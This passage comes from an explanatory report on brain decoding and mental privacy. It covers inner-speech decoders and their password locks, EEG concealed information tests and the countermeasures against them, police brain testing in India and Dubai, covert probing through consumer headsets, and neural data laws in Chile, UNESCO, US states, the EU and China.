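Kunz and colleagues published their recordings, so other groups can try new decoders on them without involving the participants. In a report on a Russian security news site, *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши* ("Your thoughts are no longer only yours"), Antipov (2026) says that a research team called RuxyTrace used the recordings in December 2026 to connect one volunteer's brain activity to Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese language model.

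RuxyTrace trained a small network to convert the signals from 128 electrodes into numbers, and fed these into the 18th of Qwen's 28 layers without retraining Qwen. Of 100 imagined sentences built from a 50-word vocabulary, the system reproduced 21 exactly and got one word wrong in another 23. Overall, it recognised about half the words.

When the researchers substituted brain recordings from other sentences, the system got no sentences exactly right, so the exact matches depended on the brain data. The method also worked with another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, though less well.

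In a test of meaning, Qwen had to choose which of four descriptions fitted each sentence. It was right 62% of the time when it first wrote the sentence out, but only 25% of the time, no better than guessing, when it chose directly. This suggests that the system recovered words and then worked out their meaning from the text, unlike the Texas decoder, which looks for meaning in the brain activity itself.

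RuxyTrace's accuracy is no advance on the original decoders. Its test of the password is more informative:

| Lock | Correct decisions | Private recordings blocked | Unlock attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunz and colleagues, live | 79 of 80 | 39 or 40 of 40 | 39 or 40 of 40 |
| RuxyTrace, stored recordings | 68 of 80 | 33 of 33 | 35 of 47 |

RuxyTrace's lock made only the safer kind of mistake, which was to stay locked when given the correct password. But its 33 successes at staying locked when it should are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. Someone who has no other easy way to talk would also have a strong reason to turn the lock off, because it ignored about one in four correct passwords.

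The system also needed about 1,000 brain recordings from the person it was decoding, so the reanalysis doesn't remove the need for labelled data. But it does show that once the data exists, someone can build a new decoder without the person cooperating again. RuxyTrace didn't try to decode spontaneous thoughts or memories.

### Moving a decoder to another implant user

Patients and researchers both want to reduce training. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls collecting data patient by patient a major barrier to making speech implants widely available. Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2025) write in *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding* that current devices need large amounts of data from each patient, collected over long periods, and that combining data from several patients has proved difficult.

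Boccato, Olak and Ferrante wrote in *BrainWhisperer* (March 2026) that whether speech decoders using microelectrode arrays can generalise across participants "remains unexplored". Other work with implants shows some transfer between people. Tang, Spalding and Cogan note in *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces* (2026) that several groups have improved decoding by pooling labelled recordings from different people. Their method, MAPA, also learns from 27.9 hours of unlabelled recordings from seven people who watched films with electrodes on or in their brains.

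MAPA hides 75% of each recording and learns to fill in the gaps. Surgeons place electrodes differently in every patient, so the model also receives each contact's brain region and its position relative to the other contacts on the same array. Without both, pretraining made the results worse than no pretraining.

The researchers tested MAPA on 15 two-way tasks involving the sound, language and images in the films. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. MAPA averaged 69.5% when its final decoding step was trained on data from the same person's session, and 60.8% when that step was trained on someone else's data. Without pretraining, the average with someone else's data was 58.7%.

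The paper's main result is that MAPA needs only about 164 labelled trials to reach the accuracy that otherwise takes 3,500. Those labels came from another patient, so the person being decoded supplied none. But that accuracy is the same 58.7%, which is far too low for a speech device. MAPA also improved decoding for the two people whose recordings the researchers had left out of pretraining, so some of what it learned applies to new brains.

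The study used film-watching tasks and did not test whether inner-speech decoding transfers between people. The inner-speech decoders of Kunz and colleagues and of RuxyTrace all depended on the user's own labelled data. Calibration also continues after the first session. Kunz and colleagues gave their network a separate input layer for every recording session, even with the same person, and T15's decoder kept retraining as he used it.

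Tang, Spalding and Cogan want to pool the recordings that many institutions collect during clinical monitoring of patients with implanted electrodes. Patients could then help build decoders for other people just by receiving treatment.

### Who controls the lock

In the Stanford system, a software rule suppresses the decoder's output until the language model detects the password. The decoder therefore has to keep processing the user's inner speech while the system is locked. Whoever runs the software could delete the rule. They could also save the decoded text before the rule hides it, and the user would still see a locked screen.

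Training a decoder to ignore inner speech offers no better protection against the operator, who can replace the decoder's weights with those of an ordinary version trained only on attempted speech, which may respond to inner speech. Neither method protects stored recordings. RuxyTrace's lock worked on the archived data because RuxyTrace chose to build one, and another team could have left it out.

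Both methods therefore protect users from accidents, as intended. They give users real control over what the device says aloud if those users trust the operator, but very little otherwise.

Researchers working under ethics boards run BrainGate2, but companies are now running their own trials. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first participant with its fully implanted device had used it to speak in her own words, including in a phone call with her grandchildren. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink's implant has done the same for imagined speech. If the company that makes an implant also supplies its software, an update could change what the decoder ignores without the user noticing.

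Users can protect themselves by disconnecting, but this is harder than taking off a headset. The BrainGate2 participants' implants connect to a computer by a cable plugged into the head, and someone who can move only their eyes needs another person to unplug it. A fully implanted device has no cable to unplug. Disconnecting may also leave users unable to speak, so those who object to an update may have to choose between privacy and speech.

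Makers could give users stronger protection by blocking inner speech before the signal leaves the implant, whether or not the law requires it. The motor-intent signal suggests a cheap way to do this for attempted speech:

send the recording only if *x* · *v* > threshold

Here *x* is the current brain activity and *v* is the motor-intent direction. With 128 measurements, this takes 128 multiplications, far fewer than a language model needs. Kunz and colleagues did not test such a gate, and it would be useless to people who prefer to communicate by inner speech. It would also be hard to lock the operator out of it permanently. Firing rates drift, so someone would have to keep adjusting the threshold, and anyone who can adjust it can also set it low enough to let everything through.

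## Police tests, hidden probing and consumer headsets

People with speech implants usually want their decoders to work, whereas police suspects often want a brain test to fail. Someone wearing a headset to play a game may not know they are being tested. Most of the evidence about unwilling or unaware people comes from an older and simpler technique than language decoding. This older technique can show whether a person recognises something, but not what they are thinking about.

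### A test that doesn't need honest answers

The concealed information test is a multiple-choice test for knowledge a person is trying to hide. Suppose the police know that a killer used a hammer, but the public doesn't. An examiner shows a suspect a hammer, a knife, a rope, a brick and a wrench, which all seem equally plausible to an innocent person. If the suspect keeps responding most strongly to the hammer, they probably know something about the crime. Researchers call the real detail the probe and the others irrelevant items.

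In the EEG version, the examiner looks for the P300, a rise in voltage that typically occurs 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something rare, familiar and important to them. A single response is noisy, so the examiner shows each item many times and calculates

recognition score = average P300 to the probe − average P300 to the irrelevant items

The score should be near zero for someone who doesn't recognise the probe. But if a question has five items, an innocent person still has a one in five chance of responding most strongly to the probe, so a single question proves little. With four independent questions of this kind, the chance of responding most strongly to the probe every time falls to (1/5)⁴, or one in 625.

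The test needs no earlier labelled data from the suspect, because the examiner chose the pictures and knows when each appeared, and the score compares the suspect's responses only with one another. A program trained on other people's data can also classify the responses. Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity*, detected deception with 86.67% accuracy using a neural network that worked across people. They describe their study as the first to use deep learning for this.

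*The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis that found the P300 test had an AUC of 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The test doesn't require suspects to reveal anything willingly, but they still have to accept the electrodes, keep fairly still and look at the screen. Examiners encourage attention by including a target, a familiar item that requires a different button press from the rest. A suspect who closes their eyes or keeps moving can ruin the recording, but the examiner will notice.

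The concealed information test yields very little information because it only picks one item from a short list. The examiner also has to know the right answer already to include it in the list. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, tried to remove the need to know the answer. They told some of their 81 participants the location of a fictional terrorist attack, then showed all of them a dot moving across a map. When the dot passed the location, the informed participants' breathing became shallower or slower and their skin conductance rose, while the others showed neither change. An examiner could therefore search for a place they didn't know, although someone still had to choose the map. The study measured bodily responses rather than brain activity.

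### Silently saying one's own name

Suspects can try to beat the test by making the irrelevant items meaningful. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes studies in which participants wiggled a toe or finger when certain irrelevant items appeared. This was highly effective at hiding what they knew. Silently saying one's own name has a similar effect and is almost impossible for an observer to notice.

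Zheng and colleagues tested the silent version with 90 people. Sixty stole a ring from a drawer in a mock crime, and the other 30 walked around the same room without stealing anything. Everyone then saw the names of six items 60 times each: the ring, a wallet that served as the target, and four irrelevant pieces of jewellery or watches. The researchers told half of the thieves to think of their first name when they saw one particular irrelevant item and their surname when they saw another.

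The table gives the average size of the P300 in microvolts.

| Group | Response to the ring | Response to irrelevant items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves without a countermeasure | 10.7 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Thieves with a countermeasure | 8.2 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Innocent people | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The countermeasure removed more than half of the difference that identified the thieves. Most of the change came from a weaker response to the ring, even though no one had told the participants to suppress it. This is probably because the P300 is largest for things that are both meaningful and rare, and the ring stood out less once two irrelevant items also had a personal meaning.

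Examiners have found several ways to make countermeasures harder. One version of the test separates recognising an item from deciding whether it is the target, so that the second task interferes less with the P300. In early studies of this version, researchers could also spot people using countermeasures because they responded more slowly. *Evidence of memory from brain data* reports that participants can learn to hide the delay by performing the countermeasure and pressing the button at the same time. The P300 still identified over 80% of "guilty" participants trained to do this, compared with over 90% without countermeasures.

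Zheng and colleagues added feedback. After each item, the screen showed "+4" if the participant's answer had supposedly been classified as truthful and "−2" if it had supposedly been classified as a lie. For the ring and the irrelevant items, this feedback was random. But the thieves cared whether they had gotten away with lying about the ring, so their effort to hide it showed in their brain responses to the feedback. The AUC for this second P300 was 86% even when they used the countermeasure.

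Despite that result, people might still be able to beat the feedback test. The participants had learned to counter their response to the items, not their response to the feedback. Someone who knew that the feedback was random might care less about it, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that.

Another way to defeat countermeasures is to flash items so quickly that they are at the edge of awareness, as Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014) did in *Countering Countermeasures*. Viewers tend to notice only the items that matter to them and barely see the rest, so they can't choose an irrelevant item to react to. A follow-up, *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces*, notes that participants in the earlier research could neither stop themselves from noticing a familiar name nor make themselves notice an irrelevant one. It says the same is expected for faces but still needs to be confirmed.

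These results fit the usual explanation of why the test works. According to *Subtle Gaze and Pupil Dynamics*, the test measures both an automatic reaction to something significant and the effort of suppressing or concealing that reaction. People have little control over the automatic reaction, which begins within a fraction of a second, but they have more control over their eyes. In *Looking to Deceive*, a study of an eye-movement version of the test, participants who deliberately controlled their gaze made it less accurate at identifying who had hidden knowledge.

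### Lie detection in a scanner

Lie detection with fMRI has a weaker record. It usually compares activity while a person lies with activity while they tell the truth:

evidence of lying = activity during the suspect answer − activity during control answers

Lying often takes more mental effort, so most early studies found more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex when people deceived or concealed something. However, *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, a 2012 review, reports that even studies with similar procedures did not fully replicate one another. The results were also mainly group averages, while a court needs to know about one person.

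*Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, published in 2013, warns that trained people could counter this comparison by doing mental arithmetic during the control questions. This would raise the activity that the examiner subtracts and shrink the difference. Arithmetic may have been a poor defence against the Texas language decoder, which decoded word meanings, but it suits a test that measures effort, so a person who wants to resist has to know what kind of test they face.

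Ghose's *Neuroscience Not Ready for the Courtroom* describes a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which concluded that fMRI could not show whether a person was deliberately lying. Scanning would also be useless against witnesses who sincerely believed a false account.

### Brain tests in Indian investigations

Police use of brain tests is probably best documented in India. Investigators there have used the Brain Electrical Activation Profile (BEAP), often called brain mapping, and a related product, Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS). Both use EEG.

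In the best-known case, a murder suspect named Aditi Sharma wore electrodes while she listened to statements describing the crime, mixed with neutral ones such as "the sky is blue". According to the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, the developers claimed that her brain activity proved she had experienced the crime. This is a much stronger claim than saying she recognised details of it, which a suspect may do because the police have described them or because they have imagined them many times. A court convicted her, and Practical Ethics' *I suggest it was Professor Plum, in the library, with the arsenic* objected that the technology might not work at all, let alone well enough to convict someone.

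Sharma had agreed to the test, but the Carnegie Council suggests that suspects may accept brain scans to avoid harsh police interrogation, in which case their consent is hardly free.

Other suspects had not agreed, and several challenged compulsory testing in India's Supreme Court. The state's defenders argued that the tests caused no bodily harm and were a softer alternative to police violence. One lower court had also held that the right against self-incrimination did not cover brain tests because the suspect gave no verbal answers.

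The Supreme Court rejected these arguments in May 2010. In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka*, Chief Justice Balakrishnan held that nobody may force a person to take a brain test, a polygraph or narcoanalysis, which is questioning under a sedative drug. The court treated the results as testimony because they convey a person's knowledge, even though the person says nothing. It also called forced testing an unjustified intrusion into mental privacy. The court noted that a suspect might recognise a probe from somewhere other than the crime, and that the P300 test lacked rigorous independent studies.

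The court allowed voluntary tests if the suspect has access to a lawyer and consents before a magistrate, and if an independent body such as a hospital does the recording. Even then, the prosecution may not use the result itself as evidence, because "the subject does not exercise conscious control over the responses". The court thus treated a suspect's inability to resist as a reason for protection, whereas people who rely on cooperation as a safeguard argue that decoding is less worrying because people can resist it.

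Police can still benefit from a voluntary test, since a court may admit other evidence that the test helps them find. If a suspect's response to a picture of a well leads officers to a weapon, the weapon can be used as evidence even though the brain response is inadmissible.

### How often police use them

India's Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that Maharashtra's state laboratory examined 132 people in 2008, 90 in 2009, 46 in 2010 and one in 2011. Gujarat's examined 27, 44, 32 and one in the same years. The 2011 figures may cover only part of the year, and Maharashtra's decline began before the court's ruling, so the ruling was probably not the only cause of the drop.

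The tests continued. Axxonet's *Brain Signature Profiling Using B.E.O.S* (2019), a presentation by the company behind BEOS, claims that 605 people were tested by court order in 412 cases, 403 of them between 2015 and 2018. Axxonet counts only 35 people at the Mumbai laboratory up to 2014, while the ministry counts 269 in Maharashtra between 2008 and 2011. The ministry's figure may be higher because it includes other brain tests or tests without a court order. Neither set of figures shows how often the results were right.

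Late in 2022, police headquarters in the state of Karnataka told stations they could use BEOS at a laboratory in Bengaluru. The following year, officers used it in a gold theft case that had stalled for 18 months, according to South First's *Karnataka cops finally solve 18-month-old gold theft case* (2023). The headline credits brain mapping with solving the case, but the police also used a polygraph. A suspect who believes a machine has exposed them may confess whether or not the machine works, so a solved case is poor evidence of accuracy.

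Courts have continued to enforce the consent rule, mainly in narcoanalysis cases. In *Amlesh Kumar Versus The State of Bihar* (Karol, 2025), the Supreme Court set aside a High Court order that had accepted a police officer's plan to test all the accused. SCC Online reports that the Court also denied the accused any absolute right to a test. In September 2026 the Delhi High Court held that a complainant can't force a test on an accused person who has refused it, according to *Complainant Can't Force Unwilling Accused To Undergo Narco Test* (Thapliyal, 2026).

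Some suspects ask to take these tests. In August 2026, three men accused of involvement in leaking India's medical entrance exam asked a court to let them take a polygraph and a BEAP test. The Pioneer's *Delhi court seeks CBI response on accused's plea for lie detector test* (2026) quotes their wish to "demonstrate their bona fides". All 13 people charged in the case were in custody. If such requests become common, a suspect who refuses may look guilty, even though the law protects the right to refuse.

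### A warehouse murder in Dubai

Police in Dubai use the P300 test under the commercial name "brain fingerprinting". In the first murder case where they used it, they showed pictures of the crime scene to people who had been at a warehouse. One person's brain responded strongly to a tool used in the killing, according to Gulf Today (2021).

A warehouse tool is a risky choice of probe because workers might recognise it from their jobs. Testing a whole group also creates a problem that the test's accuracy alone doesn't reveal. Suppose ten people take a test with an AUC of 88%, and one of them is guilty. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, and the police choose a threshold that treats both kinds of error equally, the test will flag about 80% of guilty people and 20% of innocent ones. The expected numbers are

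guilty people flagged = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

innocent people flagged = 9 × 0.2 = 1.8

Only about 31% of flagged people would therefore be guilty. Several good probes could raise that share a lot, but only if innocent workers wouldn't recognise them.

Al Amir interviewed two of the officers responsible in *Brain fingerprinting*. They had tried the device on nearly 40 mock crimes over a year before using it in two real murder investigations. The officers said that they need the prosecution's permission and the suspect's agreement, and that a positive result shows a memory rather than guilt. A witness might also remember a bloodied body. The National reported that it was unclear whether a Dubai court would admit a confession obtained with the help of the test.

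The officers' account shows that the police used the device, but the article's accuracy figures come from people with an interest in the device. The article repeats claims that US agencies found it more than 99% accurate and that nobody had beaten it despite a $100,000 reward. The unclaimed reward is weak evidence if we don't know how many people tried to win it and under what rules. Independent studies have found lower accuracy and some countermeasures that work.

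### Private facts from a headset

A suspect in a police test knows the police want to learn something, but security researchers have asked whether an app could secretly run a similar test on someone wearing a headset. *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a review, credits Ivan Martinovic and colleagues with the first demonstration on a consumer headset. They showed people images related to private facts, including banks, PIN digits, birth months and places, and looked for signs of recognition.

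The signal was weak, but the first guess at a PIN digit was still right in 20% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. In a later experiment, another team trained a 32-electrode research system on each person's responses. The team could then pick the person's real PIN from six codes after showing each code another five to 40 times.

Both methods required people to look at suspicious images. Frank, Hwu and colleagues (2013), in *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information*, pointed out that this made the earlier attack easy to detect and dependent on the user's cooperation. They hid images in a video, each for about 13 milliseconds, too briefly for the viewer to notice. For 18 of their 27 participants, the brain responses reduced the uncertainty about which faces the person knew by 20.8%. This shows that hidden probing is possible, and people can't use countermeasures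 against an image they don't know they have seen, but images that brief produce weak evidence.

More recent experiments use no probes. In *BrainPhone*, Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues (2026) tested whether an app without microphone access could work out the digits a headset wearer spoke or heard. They recorded 22,000 trials from 20 people wearing a 14-electrode consumer headset. Their classifiers recognised 87.85% of spoken digits and 86.20% of heard ones, where chance is 10%.

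A PIN contains several digits, and errors add up. If they are independent, the chance of getting all four right is

0.8785⁴ = 60%

This assumes the program already has the timing of each digit. In continuous recordings, the program that searched for speech found 77% of utterances. If it has to find all four digits, and its misses are also independent, the chance falls to 0.77⁴ × 60%, or about 21%. About three in ten of its detections were false alarms, which would add digits nobody had said.

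The result for heard digits is surprisingly good, given that other EEG decoders have struggled to tell five imagined phrases apart and consumer headsets have usually done much worse than research equipment. Another team would need to repeat it on new people and recordings before anyone could rely on it. For spoken digits, some of the signal may come from the muscles of the face and jaw rather than the brain. That would make the result less impressive as neuroscience, but the wearer's PIN would be just as exposed.

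BrainPhone still needs labelled data from the wearer. In Mandal and colleagues' scenario, the app gets this data by presenting a short prompted recording as part of normal setup. Headset and voice-assistant users are familiar with such requests, so the wearer would cooperate without knowing what the recording was for. The app learns only words that the wearer says aloud or hears. Nobody in the study had to think silently of a secret PIN, so the results don't show that a headset can extract one from a person's thoughts.

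Phones normally ask before an app uses the microphone and show when it is recording. Mandal and colleagues found no equivalent protection for raw EEG, so once the user pairs a headset, an app can receive brain data continuously without another prompt. They cite earlier audits of headset app stores that found no restrictions on what apps could do with the data.

### What headset companies collect

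Users send most consumer brain data to companies voluntarily, rather than losing it to a secret attack. In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) examined the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies for the Neurorights Foundation.

| Finding | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Appears to have access to users' neural data, with no meaningful limits | 29 |
| Explicitly mentions neural data in its policies | 13 |
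| Can share personal information with others in some circumstances | 20 |
| States that it cannot share data | 1 |
| Implies that it sells data | 2 |
| States that it does not sell data | 4 |
| Explicitly lets users withdraw consent in some circumstances | 16 |
| Explicitly gives users a right to delete data | 14 |
| Mentions encryption | 6 |

These figures support a weaker claim than Yuste's statement to Scientific American that most of the companies claimed the right to sell users' brain data. Twenty-four companies didn't mention selling data. Genser and colleagues infer that these companies might be able to, but not ruling out a sale is different from claiming the right to make one. The survey also covers only written policies, and companies may share less data than their policies allow, or more. Genser and colleagues make no claim about the companies' intentions.

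Even so, many customers couldn't find out what they were agreeing to. Eight companies had policies that covered only their websites, and nine others mentioned the headset but not neural data. When Genser and colleagues contacted all 30 companies with questions, only 11 replied.

The consumer neurotechnology market has grown since 2018. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, analysed 271 neurotechnology companies and found that brain sensors are being built into earbuds and glasses, where the safeguards that normally apply to health data don't cover the data they collect. Mandal and colleagues mention EEG headphones that office workers can wear all day, including during calls.

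Employers and schools can also impose headsets, as the Chinese factories and the school in Jinhua did, but those cases don't show that the devices measured emotion or concentration correctly. A concentration score is a single number that doesn't show what a pupil is concentrating on, so a child absorbed in a daydream might get a good one. But a teacher can still punish a pupil for a low score, and a manager can act on a reading whether or not it is correct.

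### Old recordings and new decoders

A subject has to use any countermeasure during the recording. A suspect in a police test knows when to start saying their own name. Someone who wears a headset for work would have to resist all day, without knowing which minutes will matter or what kind of decoder a company might use on the recording five years later.

The recordings take up little storage space. Mandal and colleagues calculate that their headset produces about 13 MB an hour. Someone who wore it eight hours a day for 250 days would produce 26 GB, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. In their scenario, a dishonest operator could run a decoder on archived recordings long after the sessions ended.

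Many decoders need to know when words or pictures appeared, which raw EEG doesn't include. But a game or meditation app may have its own log of what it displayed or played, which would supply the missing information. The log could even allow a crude recognition test that nobody had planned at the time. If a picture appeared often enough among others, someone could later compare the player's responses to it with their responses to the others.

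Removing names offers limited protection. Seventeen of the companies in the Neurorights Foundation survey mentioned de-identifying information, but none explained how hard this is for brain data. *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes programs that identified people with over 90% accuracy in four EEG datasets recorded during different tasks. Mandal and colleagues identified which of 20 people was wearing their headset 90.89% of the time. Picking one person out of millions would be much harder, but an organisation with a named recording of a customer could look for a match in a smaller anonymous collection.

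Deletion would work better if it reached every copy. Only 12 of the 30 companies appeared to offer both deletion and the right to withdraw consent, and some limited these rights to users in particular places, such as the European Union. Twelve companies, which may include some of the same ones, told customers that their data could pass to a new owner after a merger or sale. A user who trusts a headset's maker might therefore still have no say over who decodes the recordings later.

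## What laws and proposed rules protect

Once a company holds a recording of a person's brain activity, that person can't resist its decoding, so any protection has to come from the law. The usual legal term is neural data, meaning information obtained by measuring a person's nervous system. A rule on neural data can cover the recording, inferences drawn from it, its reuse to train models, and decoding by the state. Most existing rules cover recordings held by companies and rely heavily on consent. They provide much weaker protection against reuse for training and decoding by the state.

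### Chile's constitution and the Emotiv judgment

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity. It also requires lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information derived from it, which covers both brain recordings and what a decoder infers from them.

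Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for it, had bought a consumer EEG headset from Emotiv. The company stored his recordings on its servers, and he couldn't export them without a paid licence. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it kept only anonymised data for research. The court ordered it to delete his data and held that research use needs its own specific consent. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

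The same reasoning should apply to a company that trains a brain foundation model on its customers' recordings. But Chilean judgments bind only the parties to a case, and deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The constitution also binds the police, but it leaves the detailed conditions to later legislation, and the court case was only against a company.

### Recommendations from UNESCO and the UN

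UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, and it took effect on 12 November, according to Smedley (2025). It isn't legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, so it protects people only where governments turn it into law.

A UNESCO brochure from three national commissions summarises the Recommendation, which covers neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance. States should require either an explicit opt-in or some other legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares such data, except in life-threatening emergencies. Employers may use neurotechnology only if workers opt in and can opt out at any time, and may use the data only for purposes the workers have agreed to.

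The phrase "or a legal basis" creates a large exception, because a government can create a legal basis by passing a law. The Recommendation also opposes "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". The word "arbitrary" matters because a ban on unlawful surveillance alone would allow any surveillance that a statute permits.

In a report dated 27 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommends that states prohibit compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in the justice system, including brain-based lie detection and decoders claimed to read thoughts, intentions or memories. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) notes that a 2024 report in the same series gave neurotechnology only one short section. The new recommendations don't bind governments and have no timetable.

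The report also covers recordings that people made for other reasons. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), it warns that governments could obtain data from gaming or wellness headsets, or someone could introduce it in court, without adequately recognizing how sensitive it is. Guterres wants states to limit the storage, sale and reuse of neural data, which would help people who can no longer resist because they have already been recorded.

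### Six American state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so most of its rules on neural data come from the states. By mid-2026, Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont had passed neural data laws, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware became the sixth in September. Most of these laws add neural data to a list of sensitive information in an existing privacy law, so what they protect depends largely on how each one defines neural data.

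Colorado's law, which has applied since August 2024, treats neural data as a kind of biological data, which it defines as data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. A company that decodes what people are listening to without trying to identify them could argue that the law doesn't apply. That would be perverse, since ZEBRA decodes strangers' brain activity better when it removes information about their identity.

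California's definition has no such condition. It covers measurements of the brain, spinal cord and peripheral nerves, but excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. Consumers can tell a business to use their neural data only as reasonably necessary for the goods or services they requested (Haynes Boone, *Issar, Shugrue, Houghtlin in Risk Management Magazine on Neural Data Privacy Laws*, 2026), though this option does little for people who never find it.

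Montana instead extended its Genetic Information Privacy Act to neural data, as LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam* reports. The extension took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025). Genetic privacy law is a fairly good model for neural data, because companies can find new meaning in old brain recordings, as they can in old DNA samples. The act requires companies to get separate consent before using the data beyond its main purpose.

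Connecticut's law took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers only measurements of the central nervous system (Collins, 2026, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*). It probably wouldn't cover a wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand. Its coverage of headsets could also be disputed. Some of the headset signal that let BrainPhone recognise spoken digits may have come from facial muscles, and a company could claim that this part of the recording isn't neural data.

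Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises six rights, including mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised access to brain activity. It isn't limited to businesses. But it defines none of its terms and sets no penalties, so it is not yet clear what a Vermonter could do about a violation. An advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to recommend definitions and further protections.

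### Delaware's rules on inferences and sale

Delaware's law is the most detailed of the six. Governor Matt Meyer signed it on 2 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that a company needs consent to process neural data, and that the processing must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes the company has disclosed.

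The law is even stricter about selling sensitive data. A company may sell it only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer asked for. The company must also give clear notice, get consent and keep a record of that consent for five years. Most of the headset companies in the Neurorights Foundation's survey didn't mention selling data, but in Delaware they would now have to meet these conditions to sell it.

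Inferences count as sensitive if they reveal something in a sensitive category, such as a health condition, so a decoder's prediction of illness would count. The protection is less clear when a decoder infers that a person dislikes their manager, because that isn't a sensitive category. The law would protect the decoded sentence as sensitive only if the sentence itself counts as neural data, and no court has decided whether it does.

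Other rules cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. If an employer dismissed a worker because of a headset company's report on the worker's concentration, the employer would have to notify the worker, describe the data behind the decision and usually offer a human review. For a worker wrongly reported as inattentive, these protections may be more useful than the right to refuse a headset.

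Small developers may still fall outside the law, which applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 10,000 Delaware consumers a year, or 5,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling personal data. A developer whose app has 4,000 users in the state could collect EEG from all of them and fall below both thresholds.

The consumer privacy laws in these states regulate businesses, so they don't stop the police from decoding brain activity. They also allow businesses to comply with warrants and subpoenas. Most exclude data about employees and data from research that an ethics board oversees, though California's law covers workers.

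### Federal proposals in the United States

At the national level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which can include collecting and sharing neural data. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, points out that the FTC has to argue such cases one at a time and can't regulate medical devices directly. A company that truthfully discloses a broad policy is also harder to accuse of deception.

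The MIND Act, a bill three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, and to recommend rules. It wouldn't itself give anyone a right to refuse decoding or to delete a recording.

Another federal bill could reduce protection. The SECURE Data Act would prevent states from enacting stronger privacy rules, according to EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026). EPIC campaigns for privacy and testified in favour of Delaware's law, so it isn't neutral. But its objection is serious here, because decoders have improved faster than Congress has legislated.

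### The European Union and China

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no separate category for neural data. A brain recording is personal data if someone can link it to a person, and it gets stronger protection if it concerns health, is used to identify someone, or reveals matters such as political opinions or sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can get this stronger protection even if they reveal such matters only indirectly. Inferring a person's politics from their brain activity would therefore probably qualify, though inferring which film they had watched might not.

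The GDPR sometimes lets companies use ordinary personal data without consent, on the basis of their own legitimate interests. It limits reuse of data for new purposes but makes an exception for scientific research with suitable safeguards, and that exception could cover a good deal of decoder training. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Regulators may therefore be able to act against a model as well as the recordings used to train it.

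The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU couldn't lawfully use brain sensors to monitor workers' emotions, as Chinese factories have done. The ban doesn't cover detecting fatigue, because fatigue doesn't count as an emotion under the Act.

The AI Act is more permissive toward the police. It classifies polygraphs "or similar tools" as high-risk systems, which must meet requirements such as testing and human oversight, but it doesn't ban them. A separate directive lets European police process sensitive data when doing so is strictly necessary and the law provides safeguards. Neither rule depends on the suspect's consent. In September 2026 the EU's Ethics Advice Mechanism published *Governing neuro-AI*, which recommends an "infrastructure approach" to governing the technology, but such advice creates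 no legal duties.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also has no category for neural data. It gives special protection to biometric and medical information and other information that could easily harm a person's dignity or safety if leaked or misused. Neural recordings would probably qualify. When a company relies on consent to process such information, it must obtain that consent separately. But state bodies can process personal information without consent to carry out their legal duties, and they don't have to notify the person if doing so would obstruct their work. Ethics guidelines that the science ministry published in 2024 call for informed consent and privacy protection in research on brain-computer interfaces, but they are guidance for researchers and wouldn't stop a police force.

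The table compares the rules that already apply or have a fixed starting date. The entries on inference and training are partly interpretation, because courts have rarely applied these laws to decoders.

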